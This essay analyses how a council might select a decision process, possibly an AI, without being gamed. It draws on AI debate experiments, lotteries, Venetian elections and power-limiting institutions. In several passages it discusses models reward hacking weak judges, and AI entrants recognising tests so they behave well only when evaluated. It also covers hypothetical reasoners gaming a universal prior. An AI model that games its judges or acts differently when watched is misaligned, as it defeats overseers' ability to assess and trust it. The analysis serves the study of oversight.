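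Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined why debate succeeds in some cases and fails in others. One model solved a coding or logic problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged it. Debate clearly beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. These judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers. A single criticism produced nearly all the gain, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

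Debate can also change the minds of people who start out wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised accuracy on disputed COVID-19 claims by 6.9%, whereas consultancy did not. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people and AI models to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after a debate. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about the technology.

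| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, debate, then votes weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance, but debate did not consistently help AI judges. For people, 58% is a real improvement on 41%, but it is not far above the 50% they would have got by guessing.

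Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges should talk to each other before deciding. Discussion after the debate didn't help human judges. In panels of three copies of one AI model, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer gave it up only 18% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, a lone judge gave up a right answer 19% of the time and a wrong one 26%. The council would therefore do better to collect its judges' votes separately, and to use different models if the judges have to confer.

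In these experiments, the debaters had no chance to learn a particular judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) gave a model that chance by training it to persuade a weaker AI judge on mathematics problems. When the model only wrote solutions, it learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers, and its accuracy fell. When it also played a critic who attacked the solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained with an answer key.

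This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote increasingly long criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. With limits of up to 150 words, the debate stayed balanced, but a critic might need more than that to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think training by debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers add restrictions like this.

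### When the more persuasive side is wrong

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) measured how far rhetoric alone can move a verdict. AI debaters argued about who had committed the crime in a detective story, and 369 people each judged one debate. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The study was too small to show an effect for any single trick. Liu and colleagues also kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one of six AI models, so a typical trick may have a smaller effect.

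If only the wrong side used tricks, an effect of this size could cancel about half of a gain like the 16 points that debate added to people's accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiment. If both sides used tricks equally well, much of the effect might cancel out. The danger to the council is therefore greatest when one sponsor can afford much better advocates than the others.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that AI debaters were most persuasive when they defended what they believed. This is some evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the advantage goes to sincere debaters, who can still be wrong. If both debaters share a false belief about the river, neither will correct it.

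### Single answers and whole processes

The debates in these experiments were about single answers that the researchers knew to be right or wrong, but the council wants to know which process will reason best for ten years. Two debaters could argue about that directly, but each could find examples to suit its side. If a process decided 500 questions and got 2% of them wrong, the debater arguing against it would have ten bad decisions to describe.

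The council could instead draw past decisions at random and hold a debate about each one. The number it would need depends heavily on how accurate the judge is. Suppose one process makes good decisions 80% of the time and another 60% of the time. If debate leads the judge to the right verdict 90% of the time, about 46 decisions from each process would give the better one a 95% chance of scoring higher. If the judge is right only 60% of the time, the council would need about 840 from each for the same chance.

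Examining more decisions doesn't help the council if the judge's errors favour one side. With the 60% judge, the better process would win approval for 56% of its decisions and the worse one for 52%. If the worse process's advocates raised its approval rate by 8.6 percentage points through rhetoric, it would get almost 61% and finish first.

Judging only answers can also reward luck. In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge assessed whether the final answer was correct, not the reasoning behind it. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, points out that an evaluator can instead score the full record of how a system reached its result and penalise bad methods even when the result looks good. This suits a contest between processes better, but it gives entrants more to fake. Neither approach works well for disagreements about values.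 Debaters could expose a false claim about what a wall would cost, but no hidden fact settles how much of the bill people on high ground should pay.

### Good conduct that ends with the trial

Even a perfect judge can't tell whether an entrant will keep up its standards once it has power. Recent AI models show signs of recognizing when they are being evaluated, which would help an entrant that plans to drop its standards wait until it isn't being evaluated.

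Suppose half of the possible entrants are trustworthy and always pass the council's tests, while the other half would abuse the mandate. How much a clean record reveals depends on how often the second kind slips:

| How often an untrustworthy entrant fails a test | Chance that an entrant is untrustworthy after 100 passes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 27% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48% |
| Never | 50% |

An entrant that recognised nine in ten tests, and behaved perfectly in those, would move from the first row to the second. If it recognised every test, the council would learn nothing about its intentions from a pass. But recognising a test doesn't prove bad intentions, since a trustworthy entrant might also recognise it and behave no differently.

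Some temptations, such as the chance to extend one's own mandate, are also hard to include in a trial. The council can ask an entrant what it would do with such a chance, or simulate one, but a simulation doesn't offer the entrant anything worth betraying the council for.

An AI system's conduct could also change without any plan to deceive. Training rewards good behaviour in the situations it includes, and those may not include holding real power. In some runs, Kenton and colleagues gave the model instructions meant to make it misaligned, and training for the judge's approval still made its answers more accurate. That is encouraging while the judge is still giving rewards, but it also means that an entrant's good answers during a trial may reflect those rewards more than any lasting trait.

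### Reasoners inside a hypothesis

All these judges have human or machine weaknesses that an entrant can study. In a 2016 essay, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Christiano argued that even a purely mathematical rule, which nobody can flatter or bribe, might be gamed.

The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, is an idealised way to predict data. It covers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so a program 20 bits shorter than another gets about a million times as much weight. The prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. The programs are the entrants here, and they gain influence by being short and fitting the data.

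Some short programs simulate whole universes, because simple physical laws can produce very complicated results. Christiano imagined that intelligent beings might evolve in one of these universes and work out that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions. They could make the part of their universe that the program outputs match those people's data exactly. The program would gain weight with every correct prediction. When an important decision came up, the beings could change the output to get the decision they wanted.

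For this to work, their program has to compete with an honest one that simulates our universe. The honest program must specify our physical laws and the location of the data, such as one gauge on one river. The beings' program must specify their physical laws and the location of its output, but they can choose a location that is easy to describe and work out for themselves which data to imitate. That might make their program shorter. But they wouldn't know exactly who was using the prior. If they divided their efforts equally among a million possible users, each would get only a millionth of the weight, which cancels a 20-bit advantage. Nobody has calculated which effect is larger.

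One reply is that nobody can run the universal prior, because it requires unlimited computation. A practical version would have to penalise slow programs, and simulating a universe until intelligent life evolves would be extremely slow. The penalty would be just as large for an accurate simulation of our universe, so the favoured program would probably be a quick approximation. The argument would then matter only if a fast program could also contain a reasoner with its own goals, which is possible but a much more limited claim.

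Another reply is that the beings could cause only a limited number of errors. If an honest program of 1,000 bits predicts the data perfectly, there can be at most 1,000 occasions when the universal prior gives the true outcome less than a 50% chance, however long it runs. Each such error at least halves the total weight of the surviving programs, and that total can never fall below the honest program's share. This guarantee is strong for someone who makes millions of small predictions, but much weaker for a council that will use a single prediction to decide who controls the flood programme for ten years.

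## Do lotteries and hidden criteria remove the reason to game?

When the top scorer wins everything, a single point can decide who gets the mandate. If the landowning company's panel is one point behind the leader, that point is worth 50 million to the company. A council that promises to underuse its data makes extra points worth less. Lotteries and hidden criteria do the same in a contest with one winner. A lottery leaves part of the decision to chance, so a slightly higher score no longer guarantees victory. Hidden criteria leave entrants unsure which of their efforts will count.

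### How Venice chose its doge

The Republic of Venice combined voting with lots to elect its doge, or head of state, from 1268 until 1797. The voters were the members of the Great Council aged 30 or over, who numbered 480 in 1268 and all came from the ruling families. The election had ten rounds:

| Round | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the voters | Drew 30 of themselves by lot |
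| 2 | The 30 | Drew 9 of themselves by lot |
| 3 | The 9 | Elected 40, each with at least 7 approvals |
| 4 | The 40 | Drew 12 by lot |
| 5 | The 12 | Elected 25, each with at least 9 approvals |
| 6 | The 25 | Drew 9 by lot |
| 7 | The 9 | Elected 45, each with at least 7 approvals |
| 8 | The 45 | Drew 11 by lot |
| 9 | The 11 | Elected 41, each with at least 9 approvals |
| 10 | The 41 | Elected the doge with at least 25 approvals |

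No group could include two members of the same family. *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2020) describes the apparent purpose as stopping a family or faction from planting its own candidate and taking permanent control. The lots helped because a briber couldn't know in advance which 41 men would vote in the last round.

A rich faction could still have bribed voters in bulk before the election began. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, calculated how well the procedure resists this. They compared it with a simple majority vote and with a random ballot, in which officials draw one voter's slip from an urn and that voter's favourite wins. For a large electorate in which everyone else supports a single rival, their formula gives the briber these chances:

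| Share of voters bribed | Majority vote | Doge's procedure | Random ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 7% | 20% |
| 40% | 0 | 33% | 40% |
| 51% | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| 80% | 100% | 93% | 80% |

A briber who controls 51% of the voters is certain to win a majority vote but has little better than an even chance under the doge's procedure. For a 90% chance, the briber would need about 77% of the voters. The procedure's disadvantage is that bribing a fifth of the voters, which achieves nothing under majority rule, gives the briber a 7% chance of winning (first row), which would be worth 3.5 million to the landowning company.

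Honest minorities also gained from the lots. If there were two factions and the smaller had at least 138 of the 480 voters, then more likely than not, neither side would at some point have enough approvals to fill the next group, and the two would have to negotiate.

The procedure still had weak points. An official might not draw the lots fairly, so from 1328 a boy drew them. A designated councillor picked the first boy he saw after praying at St Mark's on election day, but Mowbray and Gollmann point out that a faction could have trained a boy and sent him to the right spot. Voters could also mislead each other. Francesco Foscari won in 1423 with 26 approvals, after getting only 17 in the previous ballot. His supporters had allegedly voted for a candidate nobody wanted, to entice others into backing Foscari, and then all switched to him at once.

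The election was also slow and very complicated. Mowbray and Gollmann designed a seven-round version with almost identical properties, and suggest that the extra ceremony may have served to show everyone that the voters took the choice seriously.

### Drawing from the top of the list

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a simpler use of chance for AI systems. A maximizer takes whichever action scores highest, however strange. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that has to win money on the stock market and isn't penalized for causing a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a reference distribution, such as the actions people ordinarily take. It keeps the top-scoring fraction q and draws one action from it at random.

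With q at 10%, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the reference distribution. The expected harm from bad actions is therefore at most ten times what it would be if the system imitated ordinary behaviour. According to *When to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that if a designer caps how much more likely any action can become, no other method gets a higher expected score.

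The council could apply this to its entrants. Suppose 1,000 honest entrants have quality that follows a standard normal distribution and scores that match their quality. Five harmful entrants have gamed their way to the top five places. The council draws the winner at random from the top of the list:

| Pool for the draw | Chance of a harmful winner | Average quality of the honest entrants in the pool |
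|---|---|---|
| Top scorer only | 100% | – |
| Top 20 | 25% | 2.51 |
| Top 100 | 5% | 1.78 |
| Top 500 | 1% | 0.81 |
| All 1,005 | 0.5% | 0 |

The best honest entrant has an expected quality of 3.24. Drawing from the top 100 gives up nearly half of that, but it reduces the chance of a harmful winner from certainty to one in 20. Whether that is low enough depends on how much damage a harmful winner would do. If the damage were equivalent to a quality of −10, the draw from the top 100 would have an expected result of about 1.2. At −40, the result would be slightly worse than that of a draw from the whole field.

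The draw also changes what entrants can gain by gaming. Moving from second place to first is now worth nothing, but moving from 101st to 100th brings a 1% chance of the mandate, which is worth 500,000 to the company. That incentive is a hundredth of what it was at the top, but many more entrants are close together at this point in the ranking.

### What happened when research funders drew lots

Research funders have used lotteries often enough to provide some evidence. The Research on Research Institute has recorded more than ten funders that have run or tested partial lotteries, with 11 new cases since 2022, according to a Chinese account of a *Nature* feature (冯维维, 2026, *基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局*). The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only among proposals near the funding line that its reviewers can't tell apart. The British Academy checks whether each small-grant application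 is good enough, then draws the winners from all that pass. A German foundation that funds new approaches to university teaching holds the lottery first and reviews only the applications it draws.

Drawing lots only to break ties may change very little. In simulations in *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation* (Feliciani, Luo and Shankar, 2024), such lotteries picked the proposals that reviewers thought best about as well as ordinary peer review did, and spread the money about as fairly.

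The British Academy's lottery attracted many more applicants. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports over 1,100 applications in the latest round, up from about 600 before the trial began in 2022. About 60% of applications pass the quality check. The share of researchers of Asian heritage rose from 13% to 19% among applicants and from 11% to 17% among award holders. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change…*, compared the scheme with two Academy fellowships that had no lottery, and also found about 500 extra applicants a year. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to judge the research.

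The German scheme saved the most work. In 2024, 5,792 eligible applicants each submitted a short outline, the foundation drew 500 at random, and 152 received funding. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* that the process cost €4.2 million in working time, compared with €13.1 million if everyone who intended to write a full proposal had done so. Women's share of the awards rose from 38% in 2022, when the foundation took the first 600 proposals to arrive, to about 47%. However, 2022 is the only earlier year in the comparison, and its first-come rule was unusual. Applicants' preferences were split almost evenly between the lottery and ordinary review.

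Luebber and colleagues weren't allowed to read the proposals, so they couldn't measure whether quality suffered. A strong applicant had only about a 9% chance of getting past the draw. Those odds matter less to a foundation with 152 grants to award than to a council that wants the single best process.

Austria's science fund also draws lots, in a programme for risky research. Its evaluators found that funding followed applicants' past citations less closely than in the fund's ordinary programme, and that project results varied more (Vingre, in *Funding high-risk research*). A funder with many small grants can welcome that variation because a few great successes can make up for the failures, but the city would have to live with one result for ten years.

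None of these studies measured gaming directly. The closest evidence comes from the Austrian interviews, in which researchers said they felt more comfortable proposing speculative ideas instead of making them look safe. This suggests they put less effort into appearances, although the programme also told applicants that failure was acceptable.

New Zealand's Health Research Council has run a funding lottery since 2013, which has also made it possible to study the effect of winning funding. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues treated the draw as a randomised trial and compared 88 researchers who had won or lost by chance. If many cities chose among qualified processes by lot, they could learn in the same way which kinds of process work, but a single city can't.

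### Buying more tickets

A lottery lets entrants game the contest in a new way, by entering more than once. Suppose four bids pass the council's quality check and each has a 25% chance. If the company submits a second bid under another name, it holds two of the five bids and has a 40% chance. The extra 15 percentage points are worth 7.5 million to it. With nine bids against its three rivals, it would win 75% of the time.

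Duplicates also undermine the quantilizer's guarantee. The 5% risk in the example above assumed only five harmful entrants. If the company could get 100 bids to the top of the list, a draw from the top 100 would always pick one of them. Taylor's reference distribution must be one that gamers can't change, but they can change a list of applicants by adding entries to it.

An entry fee would have to exceed 7.5 million to deter the company's second bid. The university institute would gain perhaps 2 million from winning, so its single ticket is worth only 500,000, and a much smaller fee would keep the institute out.

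The council could instead check who is behind each bid. The German foundation excluded identical or very similar outlines from the same work group. That was enough for a teaching grant, but a sponsor with millions at stake could bid through separate companies and have a language model write each bid differently. Stricter checks on ownership and funding would catch more of these bids, but would also add paperwork that a large firm can handle more easily than a residents' group.

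Venice had an unusually simple identity check, since everyone knew which family a voter belonged to. But the check worked partly because the Great Council was nearly closed to newcomers. Of the 75 doges elected under the procedure, 70 came from families that already had seats in 1297.

Some funders limit how many applications an institution can submit. UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, announced in 2026 that it would use such limits more actively, and would interview applicants for higher-risk awards to verify them. It was responding partly to AI's effect on grant applications. Its eight measures didn't include lotteries, although UKRI has said that one of its research councils already uses partial randomisation. Salmon (2026) explains in *The challenges of grant assessment reform* that limits make institutions do the sorting themselves, and that they may do it badly or with biases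 of their own. If each institution could enter only one panel, a university with two good ones would have to drop one, while a company could get around the limit by registering another subsidiary.

Another defence is a clone-resistant rule, under which near-copies can't raise their sponsor's overall chance. The council could sort similar bids into groups, draw a group, and then draw one bid from it. Nine copies of the company's panel would then share one group's chance. However, two independent organisers of citizens' assemblies would also share one group's chance. The company could also imitate the institute's bid to halve the institute's chance.

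Drawing one of the 19 councillors' ballots at random avoids the need to judge which entrants are similar. If five councillors want a market, the chance that some market wins is 5 in 19, however many markets apply. Councillors also have no reason to misreport their favourite. But an entrant that 13 councillors rank last could win nearly a third of the time, and each councillor the company won over would be worth about 2.6 million to it.

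The doge's procedure has the opposite fault to a simple draw, because near-copies take votes from each other. Mowbray and Gollmann give an example with factions of 200, 180 and 100, in which the two smaller factions prefer each other's candidates to the largest faction's. The candidate with 200 supporters is the most likely winner, but if either of the others withdrew, the remaining one would have 280 supporters and become the favourite. Under such a rule, the company could gain by sponsoring an imitation of its strongest rival.

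### Giving up a vote to make a proposal

Gersbach (2025), in *Propose or Vote*, describes a procedure in which each member of a group first chooses either to make a proposal or to keep the right to vote on other people's. A lone proposal takes effect automatically. If there are two, the remaining members choose between them by majority, and if there are more, a lottery picks the two that go to the vote. If nobody proposes anything, the group carries out the preferred option of a member drawn at random.

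Suppose five councillors have to set the height of a wall and would prefer 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 metres. In equilibrium, only the middle councillor makes a proposal, and the wall is 3 metres high. A competing proposal from the councillor who wants 6 metres would lose, because the two who want low walls would vote for 3 metres. If the middle councillor made no proposal, a random draw would set the height and miss 3 metres by an average of 1.6 metres. The threat of that draw gives the middle councillor a reason to propose, and the loss of a vote discourages the others.

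Gersbach's result has demanding conditions:

- The options lie on a single line, and everyone prefers those closer to their own ideal.
- Everyone's ideal is public knowledge.
- The number of members is odd.
- A member who expects the same result from proposing and voting chooses to vote.

With an even number of members, extreme proposals can win. If four members have ideal positions of −4, −3, 3 and 4, then in one equilibrium the two outermost members make the proposals and a coin toss decides which proposal wins. To remedy this, Gersbach suggests adding an artificial voter with a randomly drawn ideal position and holding a series of knock-out votes.

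The council's four entrants don't lie on a line, and councillors friendly to the company would hide their preferences. The procedure also finds what the middle councillor wants, which may have nothing to do with how well a process reasons. Its useful feature for the city is that entering a proposal takes a vote, so a faction that entered several copies would lose a vote for each, however rich it was.

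### Keeping the criterion secret

Hiding the criterion keeps entrants from aiming at it precisely, but this discourages only the minor gamers and leaves the most dangerous one in the contest. Suppose the council has ten possible criteria, each of which costs 100,000 to fake, and will secretly use one. To be sure of faking the right one, an entrant has to spend 1 million instead of 100,000. A sponsor that valued the mandate at 500,000 would give up, since faking any one criterion would cost 100,000 and raise its chance of winning by at most ten percentage points, which are worth 50,000 to it. The same ten points are worth 5 million to the landowning company, so it would fake all ten criteria.

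It also gives an advantage to anyone with a friend on the council, who could find out which criterion counts and save 900,000.

Secrecy can hurt honest entrants even if nothing leaks. When a standard is so high that good entrants must exaggerate to pass, keeping it secret forces them to guess by how much. A sound panel that reports a quality of 0.5 will fail a hidden standard of 1, while a worse panel with inside information can exaggerate enough to pass. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ganesh Ghalme, Vineet Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the price of opacity as the additional errors a classifier makes when the people it judges have to guess its rule, and identifies conditions under which publishing the rule makes the classifier more accurate.

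Changing the criterion often has similar effects. An honest entrant that spent a year preparing for the old rule loses that work, and a council that can change the rule after seeing the bids can choose one that suits its favourite.

The US National Institutes of Health recently proposed hiding reviewers' exact scores and percentile ranks, apparently so that the officials who choose grants would rely less on the ranking. *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), from a biomedical researcher's blog, suggests that recent selections may already have worked this way, since many proposals with excellent scores got no money. That is one reviewer's impression at a time when success rates had fallen from about 20% to 13%. But if officials have more discretion and applicants see less of the reasoning, applicants have more to gain from winning the officials'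 favor.

A council that gives away power for ten years also owes residents and losing entrants an explanation. Lottery results can be hard to justify too. 虎嗅网's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026) reports the objections that a draw can't consider how a project fits with existing knowledge, and that governments may struggle to defend handing out taxpayers' money by luck. Still, anyone can watch a draw and check that it was fair, which residents can't do with a hidden criterion.

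The council could get most of the benefit of secrecy without keeping secrets. It could publish all ten criteria, with its reasons for each, and hold a public draw after the bids arrive to pick the one that decides the winner. Nobody could leak the chosen criterion beforehand, and the losers could see how they lost. However, the council would have to ignore nine of its ten scores, and the company would still find it worthwhile to fake them all.

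## Must one process win, or can power be divided, delayed or taken back?

All the defences so far have left the prize alone. The council could also make it smaller.

The most direct way to reduce the gain from controlling the programme is to tax it. Suppose the landowning company's 50 million would come entirely from rising land values, and the city introduces a 90% levy on any rise that flood decisions cause. Control is then worth 5 million to the company, and raising its chance of control by two percentage points is worth 100,000 instead of 1 million. The company would lobby hard against the levy, but once it was in force, the company would have much less reason to care which process won.

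### Separating deliberation from competition

Paul Christiano, one of the proposers of AI debate, has suggested something similar on a much larger scale. In his example, Alice and Bob disagree about what the future should be like. They need time to work out what they want, learn from each other and settle their differences. Meanwhile they are competing for money and power, which pushes them to adopt whatever ideas help their side win and to hand decisions to whichever AI system is available first.

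Alice and Bob could agree to pause the competition until they had finished thinking. But a real pause would have to stop both fighting and any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. Christiano instead proposes decoupling, in which the competition continues but doesn't affect the outcome of the deliberation. AI systems would earn money, fight if necessary and keep their owners safe. Once Alice and Bob knew what they wanted, they would tell their AI systems how to use whatever they had gained.

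This works only if the AI systems do what their owners intend and can still compete. Whenever Alice's system designs a more capable successor, it has to check that the successor will also serve Alice. A rival system that doesn't try to control its successors' goals can skip this check and advance faster. Nobody knows how large that advantage would be, but a large one would leave Alice with little power by the time she finished deliberating.

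Christiano's own most serious doubt is about persuasion. Alice and Bob have to talk to learn from each other, but talking also lets each of them mislead the other or play on the other's fears. They could deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time, but when they met again, neither could be sure that the other hadn't decided to become an adversary. They might share detailed records of what had happened to them, or join new communities whose origins both trusted. Christiano expects the result to be messy and doubts that full decoupling is possible.

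While the entrants don't know who will end up stronger, they would all gladly promise to treat the losers well. If they wait until the competition is over, the winner has no reason to promise anything. The council could therefore make the entrants agree, before anyone sees a score, on what the winner will owe the losers and the districts that opposed it.

### What competition weeds out

Christiano also worries that competition does some good. Someone who never thinks seriously about how to use their resources, or whose community reasons very badly, would normally lose influence to people who do better. Under perfect decoupling, they would keep all their influence.

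The writer Wei Dai replied that this may understate the problem, because perhaps hardly anyone can reason well together without competitive pressure. Dai says modern standards of argument came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. People also use beliefs as signals, so standards of argument can drift as clothing fashions do. Competition may have spread the few standards that happened to work well, and without it nothing obvious would stop the drift.

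Dai put the likely loss from bad deliberation at well over half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that failures the wisest people alive could avoid would lose about 10%, and harder ones another 10%. He thought competitive discipline might halve the first loss and do little about the second, so by his figures it would save about 5 of the 20 percentage points. He saw little evidence that groups backslide permanently. Dai answered that such evidence would be hard to find, since nobody can see the far future, but pointed to severe backsliding at both ends of American politics and asked what would bring people back. Christiano mainly feared that people would use AI to make a bad view permanent before they could recover, and he favoured restricting some kinds of binding commitment.

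Neither estimate rests on data. But Dai's argument works only if competition rewards good reasoning, and competition often rewards something else. The laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's model compete fiercely, and their methods get worse. A society that understands metallurgy has an advantage in war, but one that gives everyone a fair hearing may not. In the city, floods will eventually expose a process that misjudges the river, but not one that bills the wrong people.

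### Postponing the final choice

If nobody knows which process reasons best, another option is to keep the important choices open. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill call their version of this the long reflection. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects their descriptions of it from interviews and other passages. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero, then spend a long time working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other galaxies. MacAskill imagines perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. If civilisation lasts a billion years, that is the same share as seven hours in an 80-year life. Ord suggests centuries, during which ordinary life and most kinds of progress would continue, and compares the period to the Renaissance.

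Ord considers a rule of keeping as many options open as possible. But an absolute ban on closing options could be a mistake, so he would instead delay the power to take irreversible steps, or require a large supermajority for them, as many constitutions do.

Somebody still has to judge which steps are irreversible and when people have reflected enough, and then stop anyone who goes ahead too soon. MacAskill says the structure needs much more work. A reader asked whether anything short of a totalitarian world government could enforce it, and MichaelA replied that nobody seems to have a detailed answer, though humanity may need a partial one to survive long enough to reflect. *Long reflection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, reports a deeper objection, that removing nearly all risk of extinction would probably require irreversible decisions about global government, space and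 the enhancement of human minds, which the reflection was supposed to settle.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed having a machine predict the result of the reflection. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky extends this idea to everyone. An AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were closer to the people they wish to be. It would act where those wishes agreed and leave matters open where they diverged. Its first job would be to find out what humanity would want to replace it with, which might be a different process.

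Yudkowsky wanted to give people no reason to fight over the starting point. Anyone could advise the programmers, but Yudkowsky would delete the adviser's name from the advice. Dennis, who thinks he should own the world, would then have nothing useful to say. Even bitter enemies might give each other the same advice, which is to distrust their present opinions and include everybody in the extrapolation.

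However, entrants can still promote their own interests when names are removed. The landowning company couldn't ask for its own panel to win, but it could recommend the process with the most experience of building on flood plains. Yudkowsky also concedes that the programmers choose the starting point, and that different starting points might lead to different final processes, each best by its own standards. Koray's self-selecting rules have the same weakness, since a process that endorses itself may still be bad.

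As a safeguard, the programmers could appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and approve or veto it. Yudkowsky was unsure about this, because an American of 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have vetoed it. The programmers would have to decide whether to appoint a judge and whom to trust with the job.

### Knowing best and having the right to decide

Suppose the council had a criterion that always identified the process with the best judgment. David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that this process would still have no automatic right to rule. Expertise gives people a reason to listen, but a doctor may know exactly what a patient should eat without having any right to force the patient to eat it.

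Estlund adds that authority needs a justification that people with a wide range of reasonable views can accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Literacy tests in the American South showed how officials can abuse the power to decide who is competent. Quality still matters to Estlund, who defends democracy partly because he thinks it tends to do better than random choice, and because people can accept that claim without first agreeing on who is wise.

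Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), accepts that wisdom alone gives nobody the right to rule, but argues that incompetence can disqualify people from ruling. A defendant can fairly object to a jury that ignored the evidence. Brennan thinks citizens can object to an incompetent electorate on the same grounds, because the state enforces the electorate's choices as it does the jury's. He suggests that voters themselves could settle the legal definition of competence, since people may be able to describe a well-informed voter even if they don't vote like one.

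Brennan's reply supports excluding bad processes more strongly than it supports choosing the best one. If three of the four entrants are competent, his principle gives no basis for choosing among them. It also gives interested parties, such as the landowning company, a reason to try to shape the definition of competence.

Even a council that trusts its criterion completely therefore needs a reason beyond the score to bind residents who never accepted that criterion, such as their consent or their ability to take the power back. The score alone can justify asking the winner for advice, or refusing power to an entrant that fails badly. Requiring a further reason for binding power also protects the council if its confidence in the criterion is misplaced.

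### Splitting the mandate

The council could give different bodies different powers. For example, an expert panel might choose where to build, while an assembly decided who paid. Dividing power reduces the total prize for the company only when the bodies have to agree. If each body could help the company separately, the smaller prizes would add up to the old one.

Suppose the company has a 20% chance of capturing any one body, independently of the others, and gets its 50 million only if every body approves its plan:

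| Bodies that must agree | Chance that the company captures all of them | Chance that it captures at least one | Value of one extra percentage point in one contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 500,000 |
| 2 | 4% | 36% | 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 49% | 20,000 |

The third column shows the drawback of this arrangement. A sponsor that profits from blocking walls needs to capture only one of the bodies, so splitting the mandate makes blocking easier. The figures also assume independence, but a company that had already captured one of two bodies would again value an extra point in the other at 500,000.

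An entrant could also use its own share of power to push the other body aside. Rome had two consuls, each of whom could block the other. In 59 BC, a crowd of Julius Caesar's supporters drove his colleague Bibulus out of the Forum when he tried to stop a land law. Bibulus spent most of the year at home announcing bad omens, and Caesar governed without him. The separation of powers held in the United States in 1974, when the Supreme Court, including three justices President Nixon had appointed, unanimously ordered him to hand over his tapes. Unlike Caesar, Nixon had no force willing to defy the other body for him. He complied and resigned about two weeks later.

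### Terms and expiry dates

A shorter term shrinks the prize in proportion only if the prize builds up evenly. If the company's 50 million builds up evenly over ten years, a two-year mandate is worth 10 million. But if the winner could issue building permits worth 40 million in its first month, a two-year mandate would be worth almost as much as a ten-year one. The council would then also need Ord's remedy of requiring a delay or a supermajority for anything that later holders couldn't undo.

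Renewal can also restore the prize. Suppose there are five two-year terms, and the holder has a chance r of winning each renewal. Counting only an unbroken run, the first term is worth:

10 million × (1 + r + r² + r³ + r⁴)

This comes to about 13 million if r is 25%, and 41 million if the holder can use its position to raise r to 90%. A fixed term therefore does little if the holder can influence the people who decide on renewal.

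For about three centuries, Roman dictators took command in emergencies and generally gave up the office within its six-month limit. Sulla took it without a fixed limit in 82 BC, and Caesar eventually took it for life. Both had armies that had already fought for them in a civil war.

A sunset clause makes a law or institution expire unless somebody renews it. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites him in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) and recommends similar clauses for major new laws and institutions. It suggests these could expire after a set amount of computation, which would suit the city's AI forum because the forum could go through thousands of rounds of deliberation between two council meetings. But James Madison's objection to Jefferson still applies. Each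 expiry creates uncertainty and starts a new struggle, so the council would have to rerun its contest each time.

Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933 shows how an expiry date can fail. The Act let Hitler's cabinet make laws for four years. The government soon banned every party except the Nazis, and the Nazi parliament renewed the Act in 1937 and 1939. Hitler extended it by decree in 1943. The Act kept its expiry clause throughout, but the people the clause was meant to restrain had taken over the parliament that applied it.

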